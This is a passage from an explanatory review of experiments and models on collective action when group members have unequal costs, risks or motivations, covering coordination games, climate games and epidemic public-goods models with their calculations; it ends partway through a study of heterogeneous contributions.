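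Brandts and colleagues suggest two explanations. Players may find it easier to guess what others in their own position will do, which matters a great deal when a move pays only if everyone makes it. Or they may feel more loyalty to others like them. The published version, *Leadership and overcoming coordination failure with asymmetric costs* (Brandts, Cooper and Fatas, 2007), keeps both explanations, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. A third possible explanation is that a lone player with a cost of 1 knows from the payoffs that the other three each need to be very confident before they move, and may reasonably doubt that they will.

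Cost became important after the first move. From round 12 onwards, players with higher costs were less likely to follow when others were already working harder. This explains why the two types of group in which one player's cost differed from the others' turned out differently. In the 1-9-9-9 groups, the three high-cost players made the larger jump in round 11. The low-cost player readily followed, and by round 12 was working more than they were. In the 5-5-5-13 groups, the three lower-cost players jumped further, but the average effort of the player with a cost of 13 fell in the next round. The other three then cut back because their extra hours were earning them nothing.

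A single high-cost member can keep a group's effort low even when cooperation would benefit everyone, including that member. A player with a cost of 13 who goes from 0 to 10 hours could gain 10 or lose 130, so a small doubt about one other person is enough to stop them. Yet 40% of these players raised their hours by 20 or more in round 11, so many were willing to take a bad bet to help the group recover.

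The highest cost explains only part of the pattern. The 1-9-9-9 and 5-5-9-9 groups have the same highest cost, but their lowest efforts in rounds 11 to 20 averaged 18.6 and 12.6, respectively. One possible explanation is that people are more willing to lead when more group members share their cost. The 5-5-9-9 groups may have had lower effort because nobody in them shared a cost with more than one other member. Brandts and colleagues developed this explanation after seeing unexpected results, and it rests on about 20 groups of each kind, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

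Because the experimenters assigned the costs, the design can show the effect of changing how costs are distributed among members while the average stays the same. It is less informative about groups in which the benefit does not cover some member's cost, since those groups resemble the first ten rounds, when none of the unequal groups succeeded. The players also could not compensate a high-cost member, choose their partners or exclude anyone.

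### When nobody knows how much is enough

People often have to contribute without knowing how much is needed to prevent a disaster. A health authority, for example, may not know what vaccination rate would stop a new variant of a virus. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* reports a Vienna experiment on this problem under both the sum and the minimum rule. Players in groups of ten each had 20 tokens. Each token a player contributed cost that player 10 cents up to a certain number of tokens and 50 cents beyond it, and returned 5 cents to every member. If the group missed a threshold, each member lost €15.

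The minimum rule required every member to reach the threshold individually, while the sum rule counted only the group's total. Some groups knew the exact threshold, which was 15 tokens from each member under the minimum rule or 150 in total under the sum rule. Others knew only that it lay between 10 and 20 tokens each, or 100 and 200 in total, with every whole number equally likely. All groups played once without communicating. The experimenters then formed new groups for a second round, in which each player first announced a nonbinding pledge for their own contribution and a proposal for the group's total.

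| Rule | Threshold | Average chance of success without pledges | Average chance of success with pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Known | 30% | 90% |
| Minimum | Uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Sum | Known | 30% | 60% |
| Sum | Uncertain | 37% | 50% |

Uncertainty about the threshold greatly worsened outcomes under the minimum rule but made no significant difference under the sum rule. The equilibria would lead us to expect the reverse. Under the sum rule with an uncertain threshold, one member's tokens change the chance of success so little that the only equilibrium with equal contributions is for everyone to contribute nothing. Under the minimum rule, any common contribution from 10 to 20 tokens is an equilibrium, which left the players with no obvious number to agree on.

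Average contributions under the minimum rule were much the same whether or not players knew the threshold, but a few players contributed much less when it was uncertain. With pledges and a known threshold, 1% of players contributed less than 15 tokens. With an uncertain threshold, 17% did, including 5% who contributed nothing. If one person in twenty contributes nothing, about 40% of randomly formed groups of ten will contain at least one such person. In the experiment, 40% of groups had no chance of success because somebody had contributed less than the lowest possible threshold.

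These low contributors had the same costs and the same amount to lose as everyone else. A group can therefore have a weakest link even when its members' circumstances are equal, because people react differently to the same uncertainty. Unequal costs would add to this problem, but this experiment did not measure by how much.

Pledges helped under both rules. They helped most with the minimum rule and a known threshold, where 77% of players contributed exactly what they had pledged. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the round with pledges always came second, but players had not learned the results of the first round. Pledges were less reliable in an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, which used the sum rule. When the threshold was uncertain, players contributed only about half of what they had pledged, possibly because they had five practice rounds in which they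 could learn how others behaved.

Identical players who know the threshold is 15 can easily see what a fair pledge is. Members with unequal costs may disagree about whether everyone should contribute the same amount or bear the same burden. The minimum rule makes that disagreement hard to settle, because only equal contributions avoid waste, but they cost some members much more than others.

### Unequal wealth and unequal risk

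Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013) combined differences in wealth and risk in a laboratory game about climate change. In such games, a small group tries to raise a target amount over several rounds, and its members risk losing the money they have kept if it fails. Contributions are added together, following the sum rule.

Cooperation collapsed when the poorer players also faced the greater risk. Rich players contributed a smaller share of their money when they were less at risk, and the poor could not make up the difference. Unlike Olson's "great" member, the players with the most money had the least reason to spend it, so the group lost the usual advantage of having a few powerful members.

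The result comes from combining unequal wealth with unequal risk, and may be partly due to unequal wealth alone. A London School of Economics article on climate negotiations reports that inequality between rich and poor players makes a group less likely to reach its target, especially if the players cannot communicate. To isolate the effect of risk, researchers have to give everyone the same wealth.

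Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2025), in *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, studied 41 groups of four players who faced unequal risks. Every player had £10, and each group had ten rounds to raise £24. If the group failed, its two "resilient" members each had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had left, and its two "vulnerable" members each had a 90% chance. An equal share of the target was £6, which would leave a player with £4. A resilient player who contributed nothing could expect to keep £5 even if the group failed, so a purely selfish resilient player had no reason to pay an equal share. A vulnerable player who contributed nothing could expect to keep only £1 if the group failed.

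Resilient players nevertheless contributed £5.18 on average and vulnerable players £5.54, which was not a statistically significant difference. How players acquired their risk mattered more. 76% of groups reached the target when a lottery decided who was vulnerable, but only 40% did when scores on an arithmetic task decided it. Members with little to lose may be more willing to help if they regard their safety as luck. All the groups had unequal risks, so the experiment did not test whether groups with equal risks would have done better.

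Malthouse and colleagues describe two other studies from 2022 that varied only risk, and their results also conflict. In Reindl's climate game, vulnerable players contributed more than the others, but unequal groups succeeded as often as equal ones. In a bargaining game by Mahajan and colleagues, people with unequal risks reached agreement less often, although those at lower risk did not exploit the rest. In all these games, a person who takes no precautions cannot pass the harm directly to someone else, as can happen with disease and in vaccination experiments.

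Burton-Chellew, May and West also asked their players about real-world climate change, and the more sceptical players had cooperated less. Perceived risk might explain this, although the losses in the game were real whatever a player believed about the climate. Sceptics may have carried their doubts into the game, or they may cooperate less in general. To find out which, an experimenter would have to change what players believe about a risk without changing the risk itself.

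## How can members with little to lose keep an epidemic going?

Unlike a player who holds back in a climate game, someone who takes no precautions against a disease can infect a neighbour directly, and the disease may be much more serious for that neighbour. In Noori and colleagues' model of this, the same people play a public goods game and infect one another. In 2026 they extended the model to networks and to members with unequal infection costs.

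### The game and the disease

Each member is either a cooperator or a defector, and either susceptible or infected, which gives four possible states. Cooperating represents a precaution such as keeping your distance. It means giving up c_G, adds to the common pot of the linear game, and makes infection less likely. An infected member loses c_I. The last column of the table gives the payoffs in a group of five when two other members cooperate, with r = 1.5, c_G = 1 and c_I = 5.

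| State | Payoff from one game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible cooperator | r × c_G × (N_c + 1)/G − c_G | −0.1 |
| Susceptible defector | r × c_G × N_c/G | 0.6 |
| Infected cooperator | r × c_G × (N_c + 1)/G − c_G − c_I | −5.1 |
| Infected defector | r × c_G × N_c/G − c_I | −4.4 |

Defectors earn 0.7 more than cooperators in the same state of health. Cooperators can therefore earn more overall only if cooperating keeps them healthy more of the time.

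The precaution multiplies the chance of transmission, α_0, by α_r if the susceptible person cooperates and by α_t if the infected person does. So α_r measures protection of oneself and α_t protection of others, and lower values mean stronger protection. In most of the simulations both are 0.01, a level of protection that few real precautions reach. With α_0 = 0.5, an infected defector then infects a defecting contact with probability 0.5 and a cooperating one with probability 0.005. Between two cooperators the probability is 0.00005. Nearly all transmission in the model takes place between defectors.

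Members choose by copying. Member x compares total payoffs with a randomly chosen neighbour y, and adopts y's choice with a probability given by the Fermi rule:

W = 1 / (1 + e^((Π_x − Π_y)/K))

Π_x and Π_y are the two payoffs, and K is the amount of noise, which was 0.5 in the first paper's simulations. If both earn the same, x copies the neighbour half the time. This rises to 80% if the neighbour earns 0.7 more and falls to 20% if the neighbour earns 0.7 less.

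A final parameter, τ, is the probability that a member revises their choice each time the simulation picks them. Otherwise, they may catch the disease or recover. With τ = 0.01, there are 99 disease updates for each revision. An infected member recovers with probability 0.3 at each update, so a typical defector falls ill and recovers many times between revisions. Noori and colleagues found that if people revise their choices quickly and the disease spreads slowly, precautions bring little benefit in time, and the temptation to defect in the public goods game decides the outcome.

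### Protecting yourself and protecting others

In a group of five without any disease, copying eliminates cooperation whenever r is below about 5. With an infection cost of 10, Noori and colleagues found that cooperation survived at much lower values of r. A more infectious disease produced more cooperation because it left defectors worse off. As α_0 rose, the disease established itself at one threshold and cooperation appeared at a higher one. Further increases then reduced the share of people infected.

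The first paper also tested which kind of protection was responsible, by varying α_r and α_t separately with r = 3. Cooperation evolved only when the precaution gave enough protection to the person taking it. Stronger protection of others lowered cooperation slightly in a well-mixed population. On a square lattice, where people meet only their immediate neighbours, it lowered cooperation more and left more people infected. Cooperators who seldom infect anyone make their neighbourhood healthier, which gives their neighbours less reason to take precautions.

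Eksin, Shamma and Weitz (2017), in *Disease dynamics in a stochastic network game*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, healthy people weigh the cost of precautions against their own risk, and sick people weigh it against the risk of infecting their healthy contacts, a concern the paper calls empathy. Above a critical level of empathy, the disease disappears quickly, but caution among the healthy alone cannot eradicate it. A sick person who stays home prevents every infection they would have caused, while a healthy person who does the same prevents only a small part of the transmission.

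The two models differ mainly in whether people care about infecting others. In Noori and colleagues' model they don't, so they protect others only as a by-product of protecting themselves, and a member who would lose little from infection has little reason to take precautions. In the other model, the same member could still take precautions when ill, given enough empathy.

### The test of unequal infection costs

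To test the effect of inequality, Noori and colleagues compared two populations of 1,000 people on a random network with an average of four neighbours each. In one, everybody had an infection cost of 5. In the other, each person's cost was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, so the average was still 5. The contribution cost was 1 for everyone, and α_r, α_t and τ were all 0.01. They varied r with α_0 fixed at 0.5 and varied α_0 with r fixed at 1.5, and averaged the results over 100 runs of 100,000 time steps each.

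Cooperation was noticeably lower when costs were unequal. It appeared only at higher values of α_0, and it controlled the disease less well once α_0 was high. Eradicating the disease completely required a larger r. The pattern was similar on a square lattice and on a network with hubs.

Noori and colleagues argue that people with a low c_I become persistent defectors because they have little incentive to bear c_G. In their account, these defectors free-ride on other people's precautions and form a reservoir for the disease, which raises everyone's risk of infection. The higher risk lowers the average payoff of cooperators and makes cooperation unstable. The simulations show that cooperation falls, but each step of this explanation needs separate support.

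### The break-even infection cost

The first step is easiest to check for a member who calculates. As in the linear game, the net cost of cooperating is c_G × (1 − r/G). If cooperating lowers the member's chance of being infected by Δ, it saves c_I × Δ on average. The break-even infection cost is therefore:

c_I* = c_G × (1 − r/G) / Δ

With r = 1.5, a group of five and a contribution cost of 1, the net cost of cooperating is 0.7. If cooperating lowers the chance of infection by 0.35, it is worthwhile only for members whose infection cost is above 2. Everyone therefore has a reason to cooperate when all infection costs are 5, but one member in five does not when they are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Raising r to 3 reduces the net cost and lowers the break-even infection cost to 1.1. This fits the finding that unequal groups needed a larger r to eradicate the disease.

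The break-even point also depends on what others do, because precautions are worth less when the disease is rare. The next table shows this for a well-mixed population with α_0 = 1 and μ = 0.3, assuming for simplicity that the precaution protects completely.

| Share who cooperate | A defector's chance of being infected | Break-even infection cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 1.0 |
| 54% | 35% | 2.0 |
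| 65% | 14% | 4.9 |
| 70% | 0% | No cost is high enough |

A person with an infection cost of 3 has good reason to take precautions at the height of an outbreak, but loses that reason as the outbreak recedes. The group of "members with little to lose" therefore changes over the course of an outbreak. In the 2026 simulations, once the disease had died out, cooperation on the random network also fell towards zero unless r was large enough by itself to sustain it.

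If everyone calculates and has an infection cost of 5, cooperation settles at 65% and 5% of the population is infected at any time. If costs are instead spread evenly from 0 to 10, cooperation settles at 63% and 7% are infected. A member with a cost of 3.7 is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and everyone with a lower cost defects. So inequality lowers cooperation slightly but raises infections by more than 40%.

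Inequality reduces cooperation here because the indifferent member has less to lose than the average member. If the disease were half as infectious, the indifferent member's cost would be 6.7, above the average, and the same spread of costs would increase cooperation. The harm comes mostly from members with very low costs, so a modest amount of inequality around the same average does almost no harm. With costs between 4 and 6, the share infected would be 5.2%, compared with 4.9% with equal costs.

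The 2026 study varied the cost of infection but not the cost of contributing. Only the ratio of the two costs matters to a member who calculates, as in Varian's model. The first paper varied both costs for the population as a whole and found cooperation only where the cost of infection (c_I) was greater than the cost of contributing (c_G). If everyone had an infection cost of 5 and contribution costs were spread evenly between 0 and 2, the calculation above would leave 6.5% of the population infected. Inequality in either cost would therefore harm calculating members about equally. The simulations cannot confirm this, because their members do not calculate.

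### Do low-cost members form the reservoir, and does it discourage the others?

A small group of defectors cannot sustain the disease alone. In the well-mixed example, the infection dies out if fewer than 30% of people are unprotected, and only 20% have an infection cost below 2. The threshold is similar on the random network, where each person has four neighbours. If unprotected people are scattered at random, they average more than one unprotected neighbour only when they make up more than a quarter of the population. Below that share, they form small, separate clusters in which the disease soon dies out.

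The reservoir therefore has to include people with more at stake, who stop taking precautions as the disease becomes rare. It would exist even if costs were equal, because nobody with an infection cost of 5 takes precautions once the risk of infection without them is below 14%. Unequal costs make the reservoir larger, and they also mean that the unprotected are the people who suffer least from the disease, whereas with equal costs they could be anybody.

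The model's numbers do not fit the last step in the explanation, that the reservoir lowers cooperators' payoffs and so destabilises cooperation. Suppose that 70% of the population is infected and everyone has an infection cost of 5. With α_r = 0.01, a cooperator is infected about 2% of the time and loses 0.11 on average, while a defector is infected 70% of the time and loses 3.5. The epidemic therefore lowers defectors' payoffs about 30 times as much as cooperators', which makes cooperating more attractive. Raising α_0 in the first paper also increased cooperation.

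A large reservoir should therefore push some people back towards cooperating, and so partly make up for the members who have stopped. This is why cooperation fell by only two percentage points in the calculation with unequal costs. The other members keep taking precautions despite the low-cost members, but they live with more disease.

The explanation is more plausible for a weaker precaution. If cooperating only halved a person's risk of transmission, a cooperator in the same epidemic would be infected 54% of the time, compared with 70% for a defector. So little protection may not seem worthwhile, and a bigger reservoir could then discourage people from cooperating. The 2026 test of unequal costs used only precautions that were 99% effective.

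### Members who copy instead of calculating

The break-even cost explains what a member with little to lose would choose if they weighed their own costs and risks. In the simulations, members instead copy neighbours who earn more, and a neighbour's payoff may be a poor guide for someone with different costs. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) criticise copying rules in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, arguing that when people differ, copying can produce "worsening moves", in which a member adopts a choice that benefits the neighbour but not the member.

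Copying can mislead people even if they are all alike. In a group of five with r = 6 and a contribution cost of 1, contributing benefits even a selfish member. But everyone receives the same share of the pot, so a contributor ends up with 1 less than a member who contributed nothing. Someone who compares the two payoffs will copy the non-contributor. A copier therefore responds to the full contribution cost of 1, whereas a calculating member would first subtract the return from their own contribution.

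Foster and colleagues prove that under a broad class of copying rules, including the Fermi rule, the average share of cooperators cannot exceed one half if every defector always earns more than every cooperator. The proof assumes that members also occasionally switch choices at random, with no bias toward either one. This ceiling does not apply to the epidemic model, because an infected defector can earn less than a healthy cooperator. Members in that model also belong to different groups, so the pot does not cancel out completely when their payoffs are compared. The first paper found that cooperation evolves easily at r = 6.

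On the random network, two neighbours who have four contacts each and none in common each belong to five groups, two of which they share. Both receive the same amount from the pot in the shared groups, so the 0.3 of each contribution that a cooperator gets back narrows the gap between them only in the other three. If their surroundings are otherwise equally cooperative, a healthy cooperator therefore earns 4.1 less in total than a healthy defector, or 0.82 less per game. A member calculating their own net cost of contributing would arrive at 0.7 per game, because they get back 0.3 of their contribution in every group.

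A member's payoff in the comparison includes the infection cost, c_I, only if that member is infected at the time, and the model then subtracts it once for each of the five games. A healthy member's own infection cost therefore has no influence on the choice. The table applies the printed payoffs and the Fermi rule to these two neighbours, with r = 1.5 and the first paper's K of 0.5. Its values are calculated from the equations, not taken from simulations.

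| Member who is choosing | Neighbour | Chance of copying the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy cooperator, any infection cost | Healthy defector | More than 99% |
| Healthy cooperator, any infection cost | Infected defector with a cost of 5 | Almost 0% |
| Healthy cooperator, any infection cost | Infected defector with a cost of 0.5 | 96% |
| Healthy defector, any infection cost | Healthy cooperator | Less than 0.1% |
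| Infected defector with a cost of 5 | Healthy cooperator | Almost 100% |
| Infected defector with a cost of 0.5 | Healthy cooperator | 4% |

As Noori and colleagues say, members with very low infection costs become persistent defectors under this rule. They start defecting as readily as anyone else, but continue because their payoff, even while infected, is higher than a healthy cooperator's, so they have no reason to copy one. They don't work out whether cooperating would benefit them. Only members with an infection cost below about 0.82, roughly one in twelve, have this higher payoff while infected.

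For all other members, copying others can lead to a different choice from following self-interest. If cooperating lowers the chance of infection by 0.35, a member with an infection cost of 1.5 is better off defecting, but will usually switch to cooperating if they are ill when they compare themselves with a healthy cooperator. A member with an infection cost of 9 is better off cooperating, but will stop taking precautions after comparing themselves with just one defector who happens to be healthy.

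Low-cost defectors also influence their neighbours, because infection barely lowers their payoff and they look successful even when ill. A neighbour with a cost of 9 who copies them will suffer much more from the disease. Copying can therefore spread defection to people with a lot to lose, which cannot happen if members calculate for themselves.

To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose everyone has an infection cost of 5. A cooperator's payoff is lower than a healthy defector's but higher than an infected defector's, so cooperation gains ground only while more than half of the defectors are infected. A calculating member with the same cost would start cooperating at a risk of 14%. Now suppose costs are unequal, and 8% of members have costs so low that they never stop defecting and always look worth copying. The next table compares the results in a well-mixed population with α_0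 = 1, μ = 0.3 and fully effective precautions.

| How members choose | Infection costs | Share who cooperate | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 5 for everyone | 65% | 5% |
| Calculating | Spread from 0 to 10 | 63% | 7% |
| Copying | 5 for everyone | 40% | 30% |
| Copying | Spread from 0 to 10 | 31% | 39% |

Unequal costs reduce cooperation under both rules, but by much more when members copy others. About two thirds of the additional defectors under copying have higher infection costs. These figures don't account for who is next to whom, and on a real network cooperators may protect one another by clustering. The figures can therefore illustrate the mechanism but can't reliably predict the simulation results.

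The two costs also have different effects under the copying rule. The contribution cost lowers a cooperator's payoff in every comparison, but the infection cost affects only people who are ill, most of whom are defectors. A low infection cost makes defectors keep defecting, whereas a high contribution cost would make cooperators stop cooperating. The 2026 result therefore does not necessarily apply to groups whose members have different contribution costs.

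The main text of the 2026 paper reports cooperation and infection only for the whole population, not by infection cost. Calculation and copying would both lower these averages, so telling which is at work requires separate figures for each level of cost. If low-cost members defect out of something like self-interest, cooperation should rise with infection cost, and people with a cost of 8 or 9 should nearly all cooperate. If copying is responsible, cooperation should be very low among the 8% with the lowest costs and roughly equal across all other cost levels, with many defectors among people who have a great deal to lose.

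### Other ways for members to learn

Researchers could also run the same test with a different rule. In *Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics* (2024), people copy only others with the same number of contacts and the same state of health. Also requiring the same infection cost would stop high-cost members from imitating people who hardly suffer from the disease. Foster and colleagues suggest rules that do not involve other people's payoffs, such as introspection dynamics, in which a member compares their current payoff with what they would have earned from the other choice. They show that cooperation can exceed one half under this rule.

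*A Few Bad Apples* (Enright and Kao, 2015) provides some independent evidence, using a model in which farmers learn from their own payoffs instead of copying others. It simulated 1,024 farms that could each choose a safer or a riskier action, such as buying certified disease-free animals or not. The disease again followed the SIS pattern. Farmers compared their payoffs either with past results or with a fixed expectation. Bovine viral diarrhoea is a real case of unequal infection costs. It does most of its economic damage by causing abortions and other reproductive failures, so it probably costs a dairy herd far more than a herd of beef cattle being fattened for slaughter.

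Enright and Kao compared two farming industries with the same average payoffs. Infection cost every farm about 0.45 in one industry, while in the other it cost half the farms about 0.9 and the rest nothing. The safer action cost 0.1 in both. The amount of disease depended on how the losses were distributed as well as on their average, and this effect varied with the shape of the contact network.

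Enright and Kao also added a small group of noncooperators, farms with so little incentive to avoid the disease that they always took the riskier action. Where risky behaviour led easily to infection, increasing this group by less than 5% of all farms could raise the prevalence of the disease by up to 25%, even when good behaviour could have eradicated it. Because they set the payoffs so that these farms would never change their behaviour, the experiment shows how much damage persistent defectors do but not how farms become persistent defectors.

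The damage can be large because precautions in this model do not protect a farm from its neighbours. A careful farmer can avoid buying an infected animal but cannot stop infection spreading from a careless neighbour's herd. Noori and colleagues' cooperators, by contrast, are almost immune to the reservoir around them.

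## Does unequal motivation always make the group worse off?

If infection costs vary more between members but the average stays the same, some members have little to lose and others have more to lose than anyone had before. Some people may then stop contributing, while others may start. Which change is larger depends on the break-even infection cost.

### Where the cut-off lies

Suppose people contribute only if infection would cost them more than a break-even amount. When that amount is 2, everyone contributes if infection costs each person 5, but a fifth of people do not if costs range evenly from 0 to 10. When it is 6, nobody in the equal population contributes, but 40% of the unequal population does.

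If the cut-off is below the average cost, everyone in an equal population contributes, so inequality can only reduce contributions. If it is above the average cost, nobody in an equal population contributes, so inequality can only increase them. The table also gives the share of people infected in the same well-mixed population as before (α_0 = 1 and μ = 0.3), with fully effective precautions.

| Cut-off | Contributing, all costs 5 | Infected, all costs 5 | Contributing, costs 0 to 10 | Infected, costs 0 to 10 |
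|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 10% |
| 6 | 0% | 70% | 40% | 30% |

Losing contributors does not always increase disease. At a cut-off of 2, too few people hold back to keep the infection going. At a cut-off of 4, there are enough to sustain it, and inequality does harm. At a cut-off of 6, inequality more than halves the share infected.

Real people seldom all switch at an exact point. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, calculate how often members contribute under introspection dynamics when they are more likely to switch the more they would gain. Suppose a member who contributes loses d, net of their own share of the return. Without random switches, they contribute with long-run probability 1/(1 + e^(βd)), where β is how strongly they respond to payoffs.

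When β = 1, two members who would each lose 1 by contributing each do so 27% of the time. If one would lose 2 and the other nothing, the average rises to 31%. Two members who would each gain 1 contribute 73% of the time, but if one would gain 2 and the other nothing, the average falls to 69%. Whether inequality raises or lowers contributions again depends on whether the typical member has a reason to contribute, but the changes are much smaller than with a sharp cut-off.

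### When infection moves the cut-off

In an epidemic, precautions are worth less when the disease is rare, so losing contributors lowers the cut-off and gaining them raises it. This feedback limits both the harm and the benefit of inequality.

The next table extends the earlier calculation, for members who weigh their own costs and risks, to less infectious diseases.

| Infectiousness (α_0) | Infection costs | Share who cooperate | Share infected |
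|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 for everyone | 30% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 10 | 33% | 7.0% |
| 0.7 | 5 for everyone | 50% | 7.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 to 10 | 50% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 5 for everyone | 65% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0 to 10 | 63% | 7.0% |

Inequality changes the share who contribute by 20 to 40 percentage points with a fixed cut-off, but by only two or three with feedback. It has a larger proportional effect on infections, which rise by 43% for the most infectious disease and fall by 28% for the least infectious. When a disease is not very infectious, the average person has little reason to take precautions, so the group benefits from having some members who are more worried than average.

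The 2026 simulations of unequal infection costs showed no such reversal, since inequality also did harm when the disease was less infectious. The copying rule that Noori and colleagues use may explain this. Only defectors with an infection cost below about 0.82 keep defecting while ill. The average cost was 5, so everyone would be above this level if costs were equal, and spreading costs out could only push some people below it. Researchers would need to repeat the test with a much lower average cost to find out whether the effect can reverse when members copy each other.

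*Heterogeneous adaptive behavioral responses may increase epidemic burden* (Espinoza, Swarup and colleagues, 2022) modelled the same feedback through the number of contacts people choose to have each day. "Risk-evaders" were 30% less likely than "risk-takers" to catch the disease from a contact, and gave up contacts more readily. When a third of the population were risk-takers, both groups cut their contacts by about 20% at the peak. When two thirds were risk-takers, the peak was higher and the risk-evaders cut their contacts by about 40%, while the risk-takers still cut theirs by 20%.

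The cautious members therefore made up for some, but not always all, of the extra risk. Some mixed populations had more infections than a uniform population without risk-takers, even though the risk-evaders in the mixed populations had extra protection. But adding risk-takers also made the population less cautious on average, so inequality alone may not explain the additional infections.

### More infections can mean smaller losses

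When infection costs are unequal, some infections are worse than others, so the number of infections doesn't show how much the group loses. For the most infectious disease in the table, everyone in the unequal population who takes no precautions has an infection cost below 3.7, with an average of 1.85. The group therefore loses 0.13 per person to infection, compared with 0.24 when everyone has an infection cost of 5.

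Each contribution also brings the group a net gain of 0.5, since r is 1.5 and the contribution cost is 1. Slightly fewer people contribute when costs are unequal, but the average payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.19. The group is better off even though it has more disease, because the people who get infected are those who mind it least.

This advantage disappears if people differ only in what they believe. Suppose everyone would lose 5 from an infection, but their estimates of that loss range from 0 to 10. The same share of people skip precautions and 7% are again infected, but each infected person now loses the full 5. The average payoff falls to about −0.04, below that of a group whose members all judge the risk correctly. The gain from real differences would also be smaller among members who copy each other, because some of the people who skip precautions would then have a lot to lose.

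### Concerned and risky people

Khanjanianpak, Azimi-Tafreshi and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of protective behaviour under different risk perceptions to disease spreading*, studied a population divided into "concerned" and "risky" people. The disease follows the SIS pattern, and everyone repeatedly chooses whether to take a precaution such as wearing a mask. With c as the perceived cost of the precaution and T as the perceived cost of infection, the payoffs are:

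Protected: −c − T × (share of protected people who are infected)

Unprotected: −T × (share of unprotected people who are infected)

A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the gap between the groups in two costs, T and c, and the groups are identical when δ = 1. A risky person's T is δ times a concerned person's, and a concerned person's c is δ times a risky person's. The ratio of T to c is therefore δ² times as large for a risky person as for a concerned person.

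In the main example, δ is 0.01. A concerned person expects to lose 10 from infection and sees the precaution as costing 0.01. A risky person expects to lose 0.1 and sees the precaution as costing 1. Risky people therefore never protect themselves, however infectious the disease, because even preventing a certain infection would be worth only 0.1 to them.

The payoffs imply that risky people can start protecting themselves only once their T exceeds their c. If δ is 0.01, the concerned would have to see infection as costing more than 100. If they see it as costing 10, δ would have to exceed 0.1. Khanjanianpak and colleagues found numerical thresholds for both δ and the perceived cost of infection, and these thresholds were higher when precautions were less effective.

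The risky can nevertheless stay healthy if enough concerned people surround them. Suppose δ is 0 and precautions work perfectly. The concerned then always protect themselves, and the disease can spread only among the risky. With f as the share of concerned people and k as the average number of contacts, the paper's approximation for a random network is that the disease dies out when:

α_0 × (1 − f)² × k / μ < 1

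Even if every contact with an infected person transmits the disease (α_0 = 1), this condition holds once f exceeds 1 − √(μ/k). With the paper's values of μ = 0.1 and k = 10, the threshold is 90%. Above that threshold, risky people free-ride on herd immunity, and their lack of motivation causes no lasting infection.

The squared term makes the condition too easy to meet. It is the probability that both people in a randomly chosen link are risky, but when a risky person is spreading the disease, one of the two is already known to be risky. That person has (1 − f) × k risky contacts on average. At α_0 = 0.1, the published formula requires 68% of people to be concerned, while the same calculation without the square requires 90%.

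The 90% threshold for a very infectious disease has better support. If a tenth of the population is risky, each risky person has one risky contact on average. Below that level, risky people form small, separate clusters. The paper's numerical results also show a sharp change near this point. But the formula and the cluster argument give the same number only because μ happens to equal 1/k in this example, so their agreement is weak evidence for the formula.

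Because precautions are perfect in this case, the concerned stay healthy even when f is below the threshold. The disease then persists among the risky, but they infect only one another. Members with little motivation can infect the others only if precautions are imperfect, as most real precautions are.

More similar perceptions do not always produce a steadier epidemic. When precautions were highly effective and δ was large, the share of people using them rose and fell indefinitely. With one set of values, precautions settled at a steady level at δ = 0.3 but kept cycling at δ = 0.8. Changing δ also changes the average perceived costs, so we cannot tell from this study whether inequality itself does harm. The sizes of the two groups are also fixed, so the model leaves out a danger mentioned in the paper, that successful free-riding by the risky could encourage others to join them.

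### Changing the spread around a fixed average

People can also differ in how easily they catch a disease, which involves no choice. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a model where people become immune when they recover, any variation in susceptibility around a given average reduces the total number who catch the disease. The most susceptible people tend to catch it early, so those still uninfected are harder to infect on average.

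The reduction can be large. Suppose each early case infects two others on average. If everyone is equally susceptible, about 80% of the population eventually catches the disease. If half are completely resistant and the other half are twice as susceptible, only about 40% do.

Once people respond to the epidemic, variation no longer has a consistent effect. In *The complex interplay between risk tolerance and the spread of infectious diseases*, Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2025) model people who adopt a precaution faster when more of the population is infected, and later drop it at a constant rate. Risk-averse people adopt it faster than risk-tolerant people, and this is the only difference between the groups, since the model has no game and no explicit costs.

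Nguyen and colleagues widened the gap between risk-averse people's rate of adopting a precaution and everyone else's, while keeping the average rate fixed. Each early case infected two others, and the precaution blocked 70% of transmission. When 20% of people were risk-averse, a wider gap made the epidemic larger. As this share rose through 35% to 50%, the effect reversed, and a wider gap made the epidemic smaller.

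The average in this comparison is geometric, meaning that the rates are multiplied together, each raised to the power of its group's share of the population. If the risk-averse are 20% of the population, their rate must rise 16-fold to keep the average fixed when the rate of the risk-tolerant is halved. If they are half of the population, their rate only has to double. The 16-fold rise does not make up for the other 80% reacting half as fast, because people who already react quickly prevent few extra infections by reacting faster still.

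In the evenly divided population, doubling one group's rate and halving the other's raises the ordinary average by a quarter. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger overall response, and the result could be different if the ordinary average were held fixed.

In the model, once the precaution was effective enough and enough people were risk-averse, the total number infected settled at the herd immunity threshold, which was half the population in that example. Making still more people risk-averse did not reduce the total, so the remaining risk-tolerant people did no further harm. Nguyen and colleagues warn against concluding that risky behaviour is harmless, because under many other conditions the epidemic never reaches this point.

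### Inequality in cooperation games without a disease

Evolutionary studies without an epidemic also give mixed results, partly because they vary different things. In *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Flores, Vainstein and colleagues (2023) placed players on a square lattice and let cooperators contribute 0.5, 1 or 2. When all cooperators contributed the same amount, cooperation survived above an enhancement factor of about 4.3 for contributions of 0.5, 4.58 for 1 and 4.8 for 2.

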